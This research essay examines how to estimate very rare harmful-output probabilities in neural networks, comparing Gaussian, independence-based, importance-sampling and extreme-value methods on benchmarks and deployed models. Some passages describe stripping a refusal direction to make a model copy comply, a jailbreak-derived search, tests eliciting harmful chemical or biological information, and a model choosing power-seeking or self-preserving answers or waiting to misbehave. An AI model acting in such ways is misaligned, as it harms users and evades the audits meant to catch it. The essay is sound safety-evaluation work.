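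Whitening does not help here, because these two quantities are already uncorrelated and have equal variances. Parulekar and Liu point out that whitening guarantees independence only under stronger assumptions, such as jointly Gaussian activations. They are discussing Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which recombines whitened components from different inputs as if they were independent. This method produced the overestimates they report.

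One possible explanation for the overestimates is that a token wins only when its own logit is high and its rivals' logits are low. If the inputs that raise its logit also tend to raise its rivals', these two conditions occur together less often than they would if they were independent, so assuming independence overstates how often the token wins. This explanation has not been established, but it does show that positive dependence between activations need not mean positive dependence between the conditions for harm.

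Keeping the correlations in the model, as the layer-by-layer Gaussian method does, only partly solves the problem. Let $X$ and $Y$ be standard normal with correlation $\rho$ below 1. When $X$ is just at a high threshold $t$, $Y$ is centred on $\rho t$ with variance $1-\rho^2$. For $Y$ to reach $t$ as well, it must exceed its new mean by

$$\frac{t-\rho t}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}} = t\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}}$$

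standard deviations. This grows without limit as $t$ does, so the probability that $Y$ exceeds $t$, given that $X$ does, falls to zero. Statisticians say that the Gaussian has zero tail dependence.

If $X$ and $Y$ are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.5, an input in the top 5% for $X$ has a 24% chance of being in the top 5% for $Y$. At the one-in-a-million level, the chance is only 0.45%. Under a Student $t$ distribution with four degrees of freedom, which is a Gaussian whose overall scale varies at random, the same correlation gives a chance that levels off at about 25% as the threshold rises. If the activations follow that distribution and an analyst assumes Gaussian dependence, the estimated probability of two one-in-a-million extremes together is more than 50 times too low, even if each separate tail is exactly right.

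### Information used twice

A network can also create dependence by using the same information in two places. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example $(x_1 \wedge x_2) \wedge (x_2 \wedge x_3)$, where $\wedge$ means "and" and each $x_i$ is a fair coin toss. This circuit outputs 1 only when all three tosses are 1, so the true probability is $1/8$. Each bracket is true with probability $1/4$, so treating the brackets as independent gives $1/16$, which is too low because it counts $x_2$ twice.

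The Alignment Research Center's pseudorandom example shows how a more careful method can still lead to the same mistake. A pseudorandom function $h$ is deterministic, but its outputs look like coin tosses to anyone without enough computing power to find the pattern. Let $h(x)$ equal 1 on half of all inputs. The first layer of a network computes $h(x)$ and passes on both $x$ and the result. The second layer computes $h(x)$ again and outputs 1 if the two results agree. They always agree, so the true probability that the network outputs 1 is 1.

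A layer-by-layer estimate has to summarise the first layer's output as a probability distribution. If $h$ is complex enough, the summary cannot capture how the extra bit depends on $x$, so it treats the bit as an independent coin toss. Two independent coin tosses agree half the time, so the estimate at the second layer is 0.5.

An error of a factor of two is harmless by itself, but these errors multiply. If harm required 40 such comparisons to succeed, the method would estimate its probability as $2^{-40}$, about one in a trillion, even though it would happen on every input. If harm instead required the two results to disagree, the method would estimate 0.5 for something that never happens. The method makes the same mistake about dependence in both cases, so whether it underestimates or overestimates the probability of harm depends only on how harm is defined.

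To fix this, the center proposes modeling all the layers at once and treating $h(x)$, on which both depend, as a single coin toss. But if the model gives probability to combinations of activations that no input can produce, a network that checks its own consistency will appear to fail checks that it always passes. If the model allows only combinations that some input produces, its estimate is the exact failure rate on some distribution of inputs. The center describes a function that is equally likely to be zero everywhere or to equal 1 on exactly one of $N$ inputs, and it is computationally infeasible to find out which. A reasonable estimate of the average output is $1/(2N)$, but a model restricted to possible activations would generally have to give an estimate of zero.

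The center's other example is a type of logical formula called a 3-CNF. It joins clauses by "and", and each clause joins up to three literals by "or". A literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. If a clause has three different variables, a random assignment satisfies it with probability $7/8$, so for $C$ such clauses the independence assumption gives

$$\Pr(\text{all clauses true}) \approx (7/8)^C.$$

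If most literals are unnegated, an assignment with many true variables tends to satisfy many clauses at once, and the product is too low. When no literal is negated, every clause is a nondecreasing function of independent variables. The clauses are then associated, so the product cannot be an overestimate.

The center suggests correcting the estimate by assuming that the clauses are independent only among assignments with the same number of true variables, then averaging over that number. For 100 clauses drawn at random from 100 variables with no negations, the plain product gives $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$. The corrected calculation gives $2.0 \times 10^{-4}$, which is about 130 times higher and is the exact average over formulas drawn this way. Grouping assignments by their number of true variables works the same way as grouping inputs by type.

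If the signs of the literals are random, however, $(7/8)^C$ is exactly right on average over formulas. This is the strongest argument for assuming independence, because it requires only that nothing in the formula's origin favours one sign. But a trained network is not a random draw, and the center accepts that if training selected a formula for being easy to satisfy, treating it as random would give a very bad estimate. It hopes to start from the estimate for a random network and update it with everything that training used to produce the actual one.

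In ARC's illustration, a detector flags an output only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. ARC would multiply these probabilities to get $10^{-18}$ only after an analysis of the model, the detector and the input distribution had established that the conditions are independent. This is demanding because the analysis would have to rule out even a shared cause with a probability of $10^{-15}$. Such a cause would make the answer a thousand times too low.

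### Correlations in the world

David Matolcsi, who used to work at the center, objects in a post on its low probability estimation research that even a complete analysis of the network may not be enough. Suppose a model misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and that each property appears twice in 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability that a prompt has all three is $(2/10{,}000)^3 = 8 \times 10^{-12}$. But people who write unkind prompts may also be more likely to write untrue ones. This correlation comes from the people writing the prompts, so the model's weights need not reflect it. If we take the three measured rates as exact, the Fréchet bounds allow a joint probability anywhere from zero to 2 in 10,000, and the upper bound is 25 million times the independence estimate.

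According to Matolcsi, ARC replies that nobody can hope for better. If the model has learned the correlation, it is represented somewhere in the weights, and the analysis should find it. If the model hasn't learned it, the estimate doesn't need to account for it either.

Matolcsi finds this reasonable but thinks it abandons the ordinary use of such estimates, since a model usually has no information about how often users will trigger its faults. The reply is much stronger for deliberate misbehaviour. A model that waits for a particular opportunity must have some expectation that it will come, and an estimate that matched the model's information would include that expectation. Matolcsi adds that, even after a year at the center, it was still unclear what matching the model's information means. For accidental failures, Matolcsi's objection seems right to me, because the prompts that arrive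 determine the failure rate, whatever the model has learned about them.

### Programs written independently

Software engineers tested an independence assumption directly in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote, in the hope that different programs will fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), asked students at two universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each of the 27 programs had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on the same million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

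The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Their separate failure rates imply about 127 under independence, a figure that Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) also gives. The published counts allow the same comparison for larger groups:

| Programs failing on the same input | Expected under independence | Observed | Ratio |
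|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 | 127 | 1,255 | 10 |
| At least 3 | 0.45 | 704 | about 1,600 |
| At least 4 | 0.001 | 361 | about 360,000 |

On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The underestimate grows rapidly with the number of simultaneous failures, as the mixture argument predicts.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. A program can test whether three points lie on a line by checking whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input that made the second fail. The shared faults found in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so contact between classmates probably doesn't explain them.

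Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how independent work can lead to dependent failures. Of all the programmers who might do the job, let $\theta(x)$ be the proportion whose programs would fail on input $x$. If we choose two programmers at random, both programs fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over inputs, this exceeds the independent prediction by the variance of $\theta$. This is the mixture proof with each input as its own type. The failures are independent only if all inputs are equally difficult, except for a set with probability zero.

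The 1986 counts give a rough idea of how much $\theta$ varied. If we count each pair of programs separately, there were 4,550 joint failures, while we would expect 128 under independence. This implies that $\theta$ had a standard deviation of about 0.0035, five times its mean.

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to one small application, and most of their programmers had little professional experience. Two recent studies found that AI-written programs also fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 AI-written programs and found 429 inputs on which at least two failed, against 115 expected under independence. Many of the faulty programs computed the circle through three points where the task required the smallest circle containing them.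 Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. So a second safeguard can be well worth having even if multiplying the two failure rates greatly underestimates how often both fail.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 programming problems and twelve language models. On ordinary tests, 66% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than independence predicts. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size, the share was 72%. The paper's baseline treats all tests within each category as equally difficult, so some of the excess probably reflects differences in difficulty, the mechanism Eckhardt and Lee describe. The increase on edge cases suggests that dependence measured on typical inputs may understate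 dependence on rare ones.

All three experiments could detect dependence because the programs failed together hundreds of times. When a conjunction is so rare that it never appears in the samples, the data cannot show whether its parts are independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the very low failure rates required of life-critical software, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom.

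## Measured errors on networks with known probabilities

We can check whether an approximation is too high or too low only where we know the true probability. With a small enough network, we can measure that probability even for one-in-a-billion events, because running the network a few billion times takes little compute.

Wu and Hilton built a benchmark on this principle and presented it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. It uses three small language models with one, two and four layers. A harmless token stands in for the harmful output, and the rare event occurs when the model gives this target token the highest logit. The inputs come from eight distributions, each of which draws every token independently. Four of them produce random hexadecimal strings (hex), English words in random order (english), fragments of Python code that end in a colon (colon), and prompts on the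 pattern "A for American, R for Return" (icl, short for in-context learning).

For each model and distribution, the researchers ran $2^{32}$ random inputs, about 4.3 billion, and counted how often each token scored highest. They picked 256 target tokens at random from those with a measured probability between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, though on hex the two larger models had only 159 and 135 such tokens. Each estimation method could use roughly $2^{16}$, or 65,536, runs of the model. A tester who drew that many random samples would see a target at the top of the range about half the time, and one at the bottom about once in 15,000 such tests.

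The "known" probabilities are also estimates. A target with a probability of $10^{-9}$ comes up only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, and Parulekar and Liu put the typical error of its measured probability at 48%, and at 15% for a target at $10^{-8}$. The measured probabilities of the rarest tokens are probably also slightly too high, because these tokens get into the benchmark only if their counts happen to come out high. Both problems are small compared with errors of a factor of a thousand.

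### Four ways to estimate the probability

Gaussian Logit Difference applies Gaussian extrapolation to the target's margin, with sampled mean $\mu$, standard deviation $\sigma$ and a threshold of zero. In practice, Wu and Hilton replaced the usual tail formula with

$$\hat p = \exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{a\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon}\right)^2 + b\right) + c,$$

and chose $a$, $b$, $c$ and $\epsilon$ to match the true probabilities as well as possible across all the targets of a distribution. A plain Gaussian tail corresponds to $a = 1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71.

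Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) starts from 65,536 activation vectors, sampled just before the step that computes the logits, and whitens them. It then finds the shortest whitened vector that would make the model output the target, which would be the most likely such vector if the activations were Gaussian. QLD splits each sampled vector into a part along this direction and a remainder. The two parts are uncorrelated, and QLD assumes they are also independent, so it can combine the first part of any sample with the remainder of any other. This turns 65,536 real samples into $2^{32}$ synthetic ones, as many as the benchmark used to measure the true probabilities. The estimate is the fraction of synthetic vectors that produce the target, which QLD can count without checking every pair by sorting the samples first.

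Recombination helps only if both parts contribute to the outcome. Suppose each part is a standard normal number, and the target wins when their sum passes a threshold. QLD then needs about $p^{-1/2}$ samples for an event with probability $p$, or about 30,000 if $p$ is one in a billion. If the target instead wins whenever the first part alone is large enough, QLD needs as many samples as random sampling does.

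The other two methods use importance sampling, so they have to find inputs on which the target has the highest logit. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) keeps the input tokens independent. It uses a linear approximation to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's logit, then makes the tokens that raise it more likely. It repeats this for 256 rounds because the best changes at one position depend on the tokens at the others.

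Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can also exploit combinations of tokens, as when the target becomes likely only if the last two tokens match. It takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time and mostly visiting inputs where the target's logit is high. Wu and Hilton adapted its steps from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks.

### Why the published scores hide the direction of error

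To compare the methods, Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss. If the true probability is $p$ and the estimate is $\hat p$, the loss is

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1.$$

It is zero for an exact estimate and depends only on the ratio of $p$ to $\hat p$, so a tenfold underestimate costs the same at $10^{-9}$ as at $10^{-5}$. But it is infinite for an estimate of zero, and several of the methods often return zero. So before scoring, they passed each raw estimate $x$ through a formula $ax^c + b$, with the three numbers chosen to minimise the loss against the true probabilities. Each model and distribution got its own fit. (They left out the target being scored, so the fit could not simply memorise its answer.) The average losses over the eight distributions were:

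| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, with MHIS ahead on the two larger models, where a linear approximation works less well. QLD came next. Its score improved with many more samples but levelled off while still worse than importance sampling's, so its main problem was the independence assumption rather than a lack of data.

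The Gaussian method barely beat a constant guess, and did worse on two of the 24 combinations of model and distribution. On a second set of scores, based on squared errors in the logarithm, the Gaussian method was typically off by a factor of about 12 on the four-layer model after its fit, compared with 14 for the constant, 9 for QLD and 5 for MHIS.

These scores don't show whether the raw estimates were too high or too low. A method that was too low by a factor of exactly a thousand on every target would score perfectly after the fit, as would one that was too high by the same factor. The fitted estimates don't show the direction of the raw errors either. The constant with the lowest Itakura–Saito loss is the average of the true probabilities, which is about eleven times the median if the targets are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. A method with little information will therefore seem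 to overestimate most targets after the fit.

Wu and Hilton plot some raw estimates for QLD and the two importance sampling methods. For the Gaussian method, they give no raw errors, even in the appendices, and they don't list the fitted values of $a$. A value well below 0.71 would suggest that the plain Gaussian tail was too thin. Without these figures, readers can't tell from the published benchmark whether plain Gaussian extrapolation was too low or too high.

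The Gaussian errors are erratic. The fit can correct an error that is the same for every target or grows steadily as the targets get rarer, but the corrected method still hardly beats a constant. The number of standard deviations between a target's average margin and zero must therefore be a poor guide to how rare the target is, at least within this range of four orders of magnitude.

### Raw errors

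Parulekar and Liu ran the same benchmark without the fit and fixed a bug in the public QLD code, which improved QLD's results. ITGIS and MHIS often returned zero for the rarest targets because they had found no input that produced the target. QLD's overestimates were worst at the lowest probabilities.

Their own method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), breaks the rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with 2,000 sampled activation vectors and computes the target's margin for each. It sets a threshold that 40% of the vectors exceed, discards the rest, and copies the survivors until there are 2,000 again. To make the copies differ, it tries 900 small random moves on each vector and rejects any that would put the margin below the threshold. It then raises the threshold and repeats until the threshold reaches zero, where the target wins. The estimate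 is the product of the surviving fractions. At 40% per round, an event with a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds.

This product doesn't require the rounds to be independent, because each fraction is a probability given that the vector has passed the earlier thresholds. The approximation comes from the random moves, which have to follow some distribution over activations. Nobody has a formula for the true distribution, so Parulekar and Liu assume that each whitened coordinate independently follows a Student $t$ distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. Even with perfect sampling, GA-AMLS would therefore estimate the target's probability under this fitted distribution, which may differ from its probability on real inputs.

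On average, GA-AMLS came closer to the truth than QLD, but on the two-layer model it took about 400 seconds per target, while QLD took just over one. Its errors also varied more between targets. In repeated runs on ten combinations of model and distribution, their standard deviation was 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.6 to 1.8 for QLD. Rerunning GA-AMLS on the same target typically changed the estimate by no more than a tenth of an order of magnitude, so five runs could give nearly the same estimate and all be a thousand times too low.

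The deep underestimates were most visible on hex. To find the cause, Parulekar and Liu took 12 hex targets from the two-layer model, changed the fitted distribution, and counted the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low:

| Distribution assumed for each coordinate | At least 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|
| Student $t$, 3 degrees of freedom | 0 of 12 |
| Student $t$, 5 degrees of freedom (the default) | 1 of 12 |
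| Student $t$, 10 degrees of freedom | 6 of 12 |
| Gaussian | 11 of 12 |

Poor sampling does not seem to be the explanation. The random moves succeeded about as often as they should, and a vector's margin lost most of its correlation with earlier values within about 13 of the 900 steps. Replacing the default with a joint Student $t$ distribution, in which many coordinates can become extreme together, removed even the one remaining failure. This suggests that the assumption of independent coordinates is part of the problem.

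The Gaussian row is fairly direct evidence that a Gaussian approximation can badly underestimate tail probabilities in a trained language model. But the row covers only twelve targets with one run each, and the choice of distribution made little difference on colon and english. The Gaussian was also fitted to activations, whereas Gaussian Logit Difference fits one to the margin.

Some of the Student $t$ distributions' improvement may come from the fitted distribution being too wide, rather than from its heavy tails. The default distribution, as defined in the pseudocode, has a standard deviation of 1.29 in each coordinate, while the whitened activations have a standard deviation of 1. For a Gaussian, that extra width would make a six-standard-deviation event about 1,700 times more likely.

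### How the loss function decides the ranking

To score estimates of zero without a fit, Parulekar and Liu introduced the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. In its basic form it is

$$p^{\alpha-2}\int_p^{\hat p} (t-p)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how much more an underestimate costs than an overestimate by the same factor. At $\alpha = 1.5$ the two cost the same, and at $\alpha = 2$ with $\varepsilon = 0$ the formula is exactly the Itakura–Saito loss. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, the costs are:

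| Estimate | $\alpha = 1.5$ | $\alpha = 2$ | $\alpha = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 | 40.5 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 | 499,000 |

The choice of $\alpha$ reverses the ranking of QLD and GA-AMLS. These are their average losses over the eight distributions:

| | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
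|---|---|---|---|
| QLD, $\alpha = 1.5$ | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| GA-AMLS, $\alpha = 1.5$ | 17 | 51 | 28 |
| QLD, $\alpha = 2$ | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS, $\alpha = 2$ | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

With equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, GA-AMLS does clearly better on two models and roughly ties with QLD on the two-layer model. The tie is due entirely to hex, without which the two-layer averages would be 19 for GA-AMLS and 52 for QLD. When underestimates carry the larger penalty, QLD does better on all three models because it usually overestimates.

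The advantage of GA-AMLS at $\alpha = 1.5$ also depends on how rare the targets are. On the one-layer model, QLD's average loss was 139 for the rarest group of targets, the same as if every estimate were off by a factor of about 5,000. For the most common group, it was 14, the same as if every estimate were off by a factor of about 80. On the two larger models, QLD beat GA-AMLS for targets with probabilities above about $5 \times 10^{-7}$.

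QLD's independence assumption led it to overestimate the probabilities of most targets but severely underestimate a few, so its estimates can't be treated as safe upper bounds. The underestimates are evident from its losses at $\alpha = 2$, where even a billionfold overestimate produces a loss of less than 20. On hex, QLD's average loss was about 14,600 for the two-layer model and 6,750 for the four-layer model. Averages that large require underestimates, and the estimate for at least one target in the two-layer model must have been more than 14,000 times too low.

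For audits of catastrophic risk, Parulekar and Liu suggest an $\alpha$ between 3 and 6. This fits the priorities of such an audit, but an estimator that uses no information about the target can still score well. At $\alpha = 3$, answering "one in 100,000" for every target in the benchmark would give a loss of less than 0.5 on each, while a single tenfold underestimate gives a loss of 40. A good score under this loss shows that a method avoided underestimates on the targets tested, but it is weak evidence that the method can distinguish a one-in-a-million target from a one-in-a-billion one.

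### Wide networks with random weights

Random networks allow a cleaner test of what a Gaussian approximation leaves out. Wu and colleagues developed a method for these networks, called cumulant propagation, that starts with the cumulants of the Gaussian inputs and computes those of each layer in turn, without running any samples through the network. Multiplication by a weight matrix can be handled exactly, because the cumulants of a weighted sum follow from those of its terms, but the rectifiers require an approximation. The method expands the rectifier in Hermite polynomials, which are suited to Gaussian variables, and keeps only some of the terms that contribute to each new cumulant.

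If the method tracks only means and covariances, it amounts to a layer-by-layer Gaussian approximation. If it tracks cumulants up to order $K$, the mean squared error of the estimated average output shrinks in proportion to $1/n^K$ as the width $n$ grows. This rate depends on careful treatment of each neuron's own variance and higher powers. When Wu and colleagues removed that part of the method, the error stopped shrinking with width.

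The networks had a width of 256 and four hidden layers. To create rare events, the final rectifier was replaced with a threshold, so that the output is 1 if a weighted sum exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. Cumulant propagation up to third order took about as much computation as $N = 5{,}695$ random samples. Its relative error stayed below 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than $1/N$, or about two in a million. It remained the best method until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than $1/N$, or around two in a hundred million.

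Gaussian extrapolation lost accuracy by ignoring the higher cumulants. When based on samples, it did worse than a version that also measured the third cumulant, and that version did worse than cumulant propagation. Replacing the sampled mean and variance with propagated ones hardly changed the Gaussian results, so more samples would not have helped much. At the smallest probabilities, no method did much better than always estimating zero.

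Wu and colleagues report the size of these errors but not their direction. Their measure does limit how far Gaussian extrapolation can have overestimated. An answer of zero has a relative error of 100%, and so does an estimate of twice the true probability. Where Gaussian extrapolation had a lower error than that, its estimates can't typically have been more than about twice the truth. But an estimate ten times too low has an error of 90%, and one a million times too low has an error of almost exactly 100%, so the size of an underestimate is hard to infer from this measure. With random weights we would expect errors in both directions, because the skewness can have either sign.

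The theoretical guarantees apply only on average over random weights. For trained networks, Wu and colleagues expect to need a method that separates the structure learned in training from the randomness that remains in the weights.

### Forecasts for deployed models

The clearest evidence of one-sided error comes from larger models and a slightly different problem. Jones and colleagues study a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a model responds to it with a specified behaviour. They measure this probability on 100 to 1,000 queries and try to forecast the highest value among 10,000 to 90,000 new queries from the same source. In their main experiments, the behaviour is giving a specific piece of harmful information about one of 19 chemical or biological topics. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

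A query with elicitation probability $r$ has the score $\psi = -\log(-\log r)$, which rises with $r$. In extreme value theory, the distribution of the largest of many random draws approaches one of three standard shapes under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, so the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score above $\psi$ should fall along a straight line when $\psi$ is large. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

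The baseline is a Gaussian extrapolation, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores and reads the extreme values off its tail. This is equivalent to fitting a log-normal distribution to $-\log r$. The maximum of many normal variables also approaches the Gumbel shape, so the two methods are compatible in theory. In practice, the baseline's fit depends mostly on ordinary queries, while the extreme-value method uses only the riskiest ones.

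| Average errors in orders of magnitude | Extreme-value method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of these forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Frequency of queries above a danger threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| The same frequency, after averaging forecasts | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The baseline was too low in 72% of cases, whereas an unbiased forecast would be too low in about half. Its underestimates also tended to be larger than those of the extreme-value method. The difference between the methods is much greater when they forecast how often a query's elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. The baseline was typically wrong by a factor of several thousand on this measure, because a moderate underestimate of the highest scores leads to an enormous underestimate of how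 many queries exceed the threshold.

Averaging forecasts from many different evaluation sets halved the error of the extreme-value method but barely changed that of the baseline. Random errors would have partly cancelled out, so most of the baseline's error must be a bias shared by all the evaluation sets. Larger sets did not help it either. Its average error was 3.3 orders of magnitude with 100 queries and 4.0 with 1,000. (The two figures are not strictly comparable, because each covers only cases in which the behaviour was too rare to expect in the evaluation set.)

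The extreme-value method's forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of the rest were very far off. In a separate test on choosing between automated red teams, the method tended to overestimate slightly, and more so for longer forecasts. We would expect this if the true tail bends downwards, as the tail of a normal distribution does, while the fitted line continues straight.

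In a second experiment, on misaligned actions, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and measured how often each led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. When they forecast the frequency of such prompts, the extreme-value method was off by about 1.1 orders of magnitude on average and the baseline by 4.1. When they combined answers over random groups of questions and forecast the highest value, the two methods did about equally well. None of these forecasts extends more than three orders of magnitude beyond the evaluation set.

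### Whether the underestimation is systematic

"Systematic" could mean that the errors usually fall on one side. Experiments that report a direction for Gaussian extrapolation mostly find underestimates, in the log-normal forecasts by Jones and colleagues and on the hex targets tested by Parulekar and Liu. But hex was one of three distributions in that test, and the other two were largely insensitive to the choice of a Gaussian. The independence assumption in QLD usually led to overestimates. So it is plausible that Gaussian fits to the bulk of the data systematically underestimate rare probabilities, but it would be wrong to say this of all approximations based on a network's internals.

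The evidence is mixed on whether the error is regular enough to correct. The baseline's bias in the forecasting experiments looks fairly regular, and a developer with access to the true frequencies could probably reduce it. On the benchmark, however, Wu and Hilton corrected the Gaussian method using four adjustable numbers, fitted to the true probabilities of other targets from the same model and distribution, and it still did little better than a constant guess. An analyst estimating the probability of a real catastrophe would have to choose the correction without knowing any such true probabilities.

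## Why unbiased estimates can still understate a risk

When failures are rare, the fraction of failures in a small random sample is right on average but nearly always zero, and more elaborate estimators can have the same problem. Suppose a procedure has a 0.1% chance of returning $10^{-6}$ and otherwise returns zero. Its average is $0.001 \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-9}$, so it is unbiased if the true probability is $10^{-9}$, yet it is too low 99.9% of the time. There is a 90% chance that a hundred runs will all return zero, and it takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of at least one nonzero result.

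The errors are lopsided because a probability estimate can't go below zero. An unbiased estimate can exceed 20 times the true value at most 5% of the time, since otherwise its average would be too high. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a lower bound on the risk with 95% confidence. Nothing similar works in the other direction, because an estimate of zero stays zero whatever we multiply it by. So a high unbiased estimate is good evidence of a substantial risk, but a low one may mean very little. (Whether a decision needs more than an average is a separate question.)

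### Failures that importance sampling misses

Importance sampling can behave much like this procedure. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of an output $x$ under the original distribution and $Q(x)$ its probability under the proposal, the distribution that the analyst actually samples from. Let $h(x)$ be 1 for harmful outputs and 0 for the rest. From $n$ samples, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i), \qquad x_i \sim Q.$$

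Each term has the right average because $Q$ cancels:

$$\sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,h(x) = \sum_x P(x)\,h(x) = p.$$

The cancellation works only if $Q$ gives some probability to every harmful output that $P$ can produce. If $Q$ gives some of them zero probability, the average of the estimate leaves them out and is always too low.

The problem is harder to notice when the proposal covers every failure but almost never samples some of them. Suppose a model has two kinds of harmful output. The first has a probability of $10^{-7}$ under $P$, and the proposal produces it half the time. The second has a probability of $10^{-5}$ under $P$, but the proposal produces it only once in a million samples. The true risk is $1.01 \times 10^{-5}$, almost all of it from the second kind.

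Although the estimator is unbiased, an analyst who draws 1,000 samples has a 99.9% chance of seeing only outputs of the first kind. The estimate is then near $10^{-7}$, about a hundred times too low. In the other 0.1% of cases, a single output of the second kind gets a weight of 10 and raises the estimate to about 0.01, roughly a thousand times too high.

The usual error bar does not reveal the problem, because analysts calculate it from the spread of the weighted samples, which all come from the failures that the proposal found. In this example, the reported standard error is about 3% of the estimate, or $3 \times 10^{-9}$. The true standard error is $3 \times 10^{-4}$, which is 100,000 times larger. Another common check, whether the weights average 1 over all samples, harmful or not, also misses the problem, because missing the second kind of failure lowers that average by only one part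 in 100,000, far too little to notice.

Plain random sampling would do better here, because it would find the second kind of failure about once in 100,000 samples, while the proposal needs a million. If a proposal finds no failures, the estimate is zero, which is at least suspicious. ITGIS and MHIS often returned zero for the rarest targets on the token benchmark. But if a proposal finds one kind of failure and misses a more common one, the estimate looks plausible and has a small error bar.

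### Sampling from a less safe copy of the model

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate how often a chatbot gives a harmful answer to one particular request. They sample answers from a less safe copy of the same model, which serves as the proposal distribution. To make the copy, they compare the model's average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusing. They then remove part of that direction from the activations in every layer, which makes the copy more likely to comply. This technique, called activation steering, requires no further training.

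A copy that complies too readily writes answers the original would hardly ever write, so the weights become erratic. Angell and colleagues bring the copy closer to the original by mixing the two models' probabilities for each next token and by having the copy write only the first part of an answer, with the original writing the rest. For each target model, they choose the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point on 10% of the requests, and use the same settings for all the requests.

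They tested the method on the five open models and 313 harmful requests from their repeated-sampling experiment. With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally matched the share of harmful answers among 10,000 drawn by ordinary sampling. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and that 500 are enough for probabilities around $10^{-4}$. An analyst who drew 500 answers by ordinary sampling would miss such an event 95% of the time. On two of the models, they also estimated how often harmless but leading questions drew flattery or invented facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for rarer behaviours.

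This is good evidence that the method works for probabilities that 10,000 samples can measure. It is much weaker evidence for smaller ones, because the comparison leaves out every request for which none of the 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful. That excludes 73% of the requests for Phi-4 and 82% for Olmo-3-7B. Finding no harmful answers in 10,000 rules out only probabilities above about $3 \times 10^{-4}$. One of the published estimates for Phi-4 is $5 \times 10^{-12}$. If the true probability were a million times higher, 10,000 ordinary answers would still include no harmful ones about 95% of the time.

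Angell and colleagues satisfy the formal condition for unbiasedness. The proposal can produce any answer the original model can, as long as the original has some weight in the mixture. But they mix the models token by token, so the longer an answer is, the rarer it can become under the proposal relative to the original. With equal weights, a 100-token answer could be up to $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, times rarer. Choosing one of the two models at random for the whole answer would cap that ratio at 2. Even then, half of the samples would come from the original model, where failures are as rare as before.

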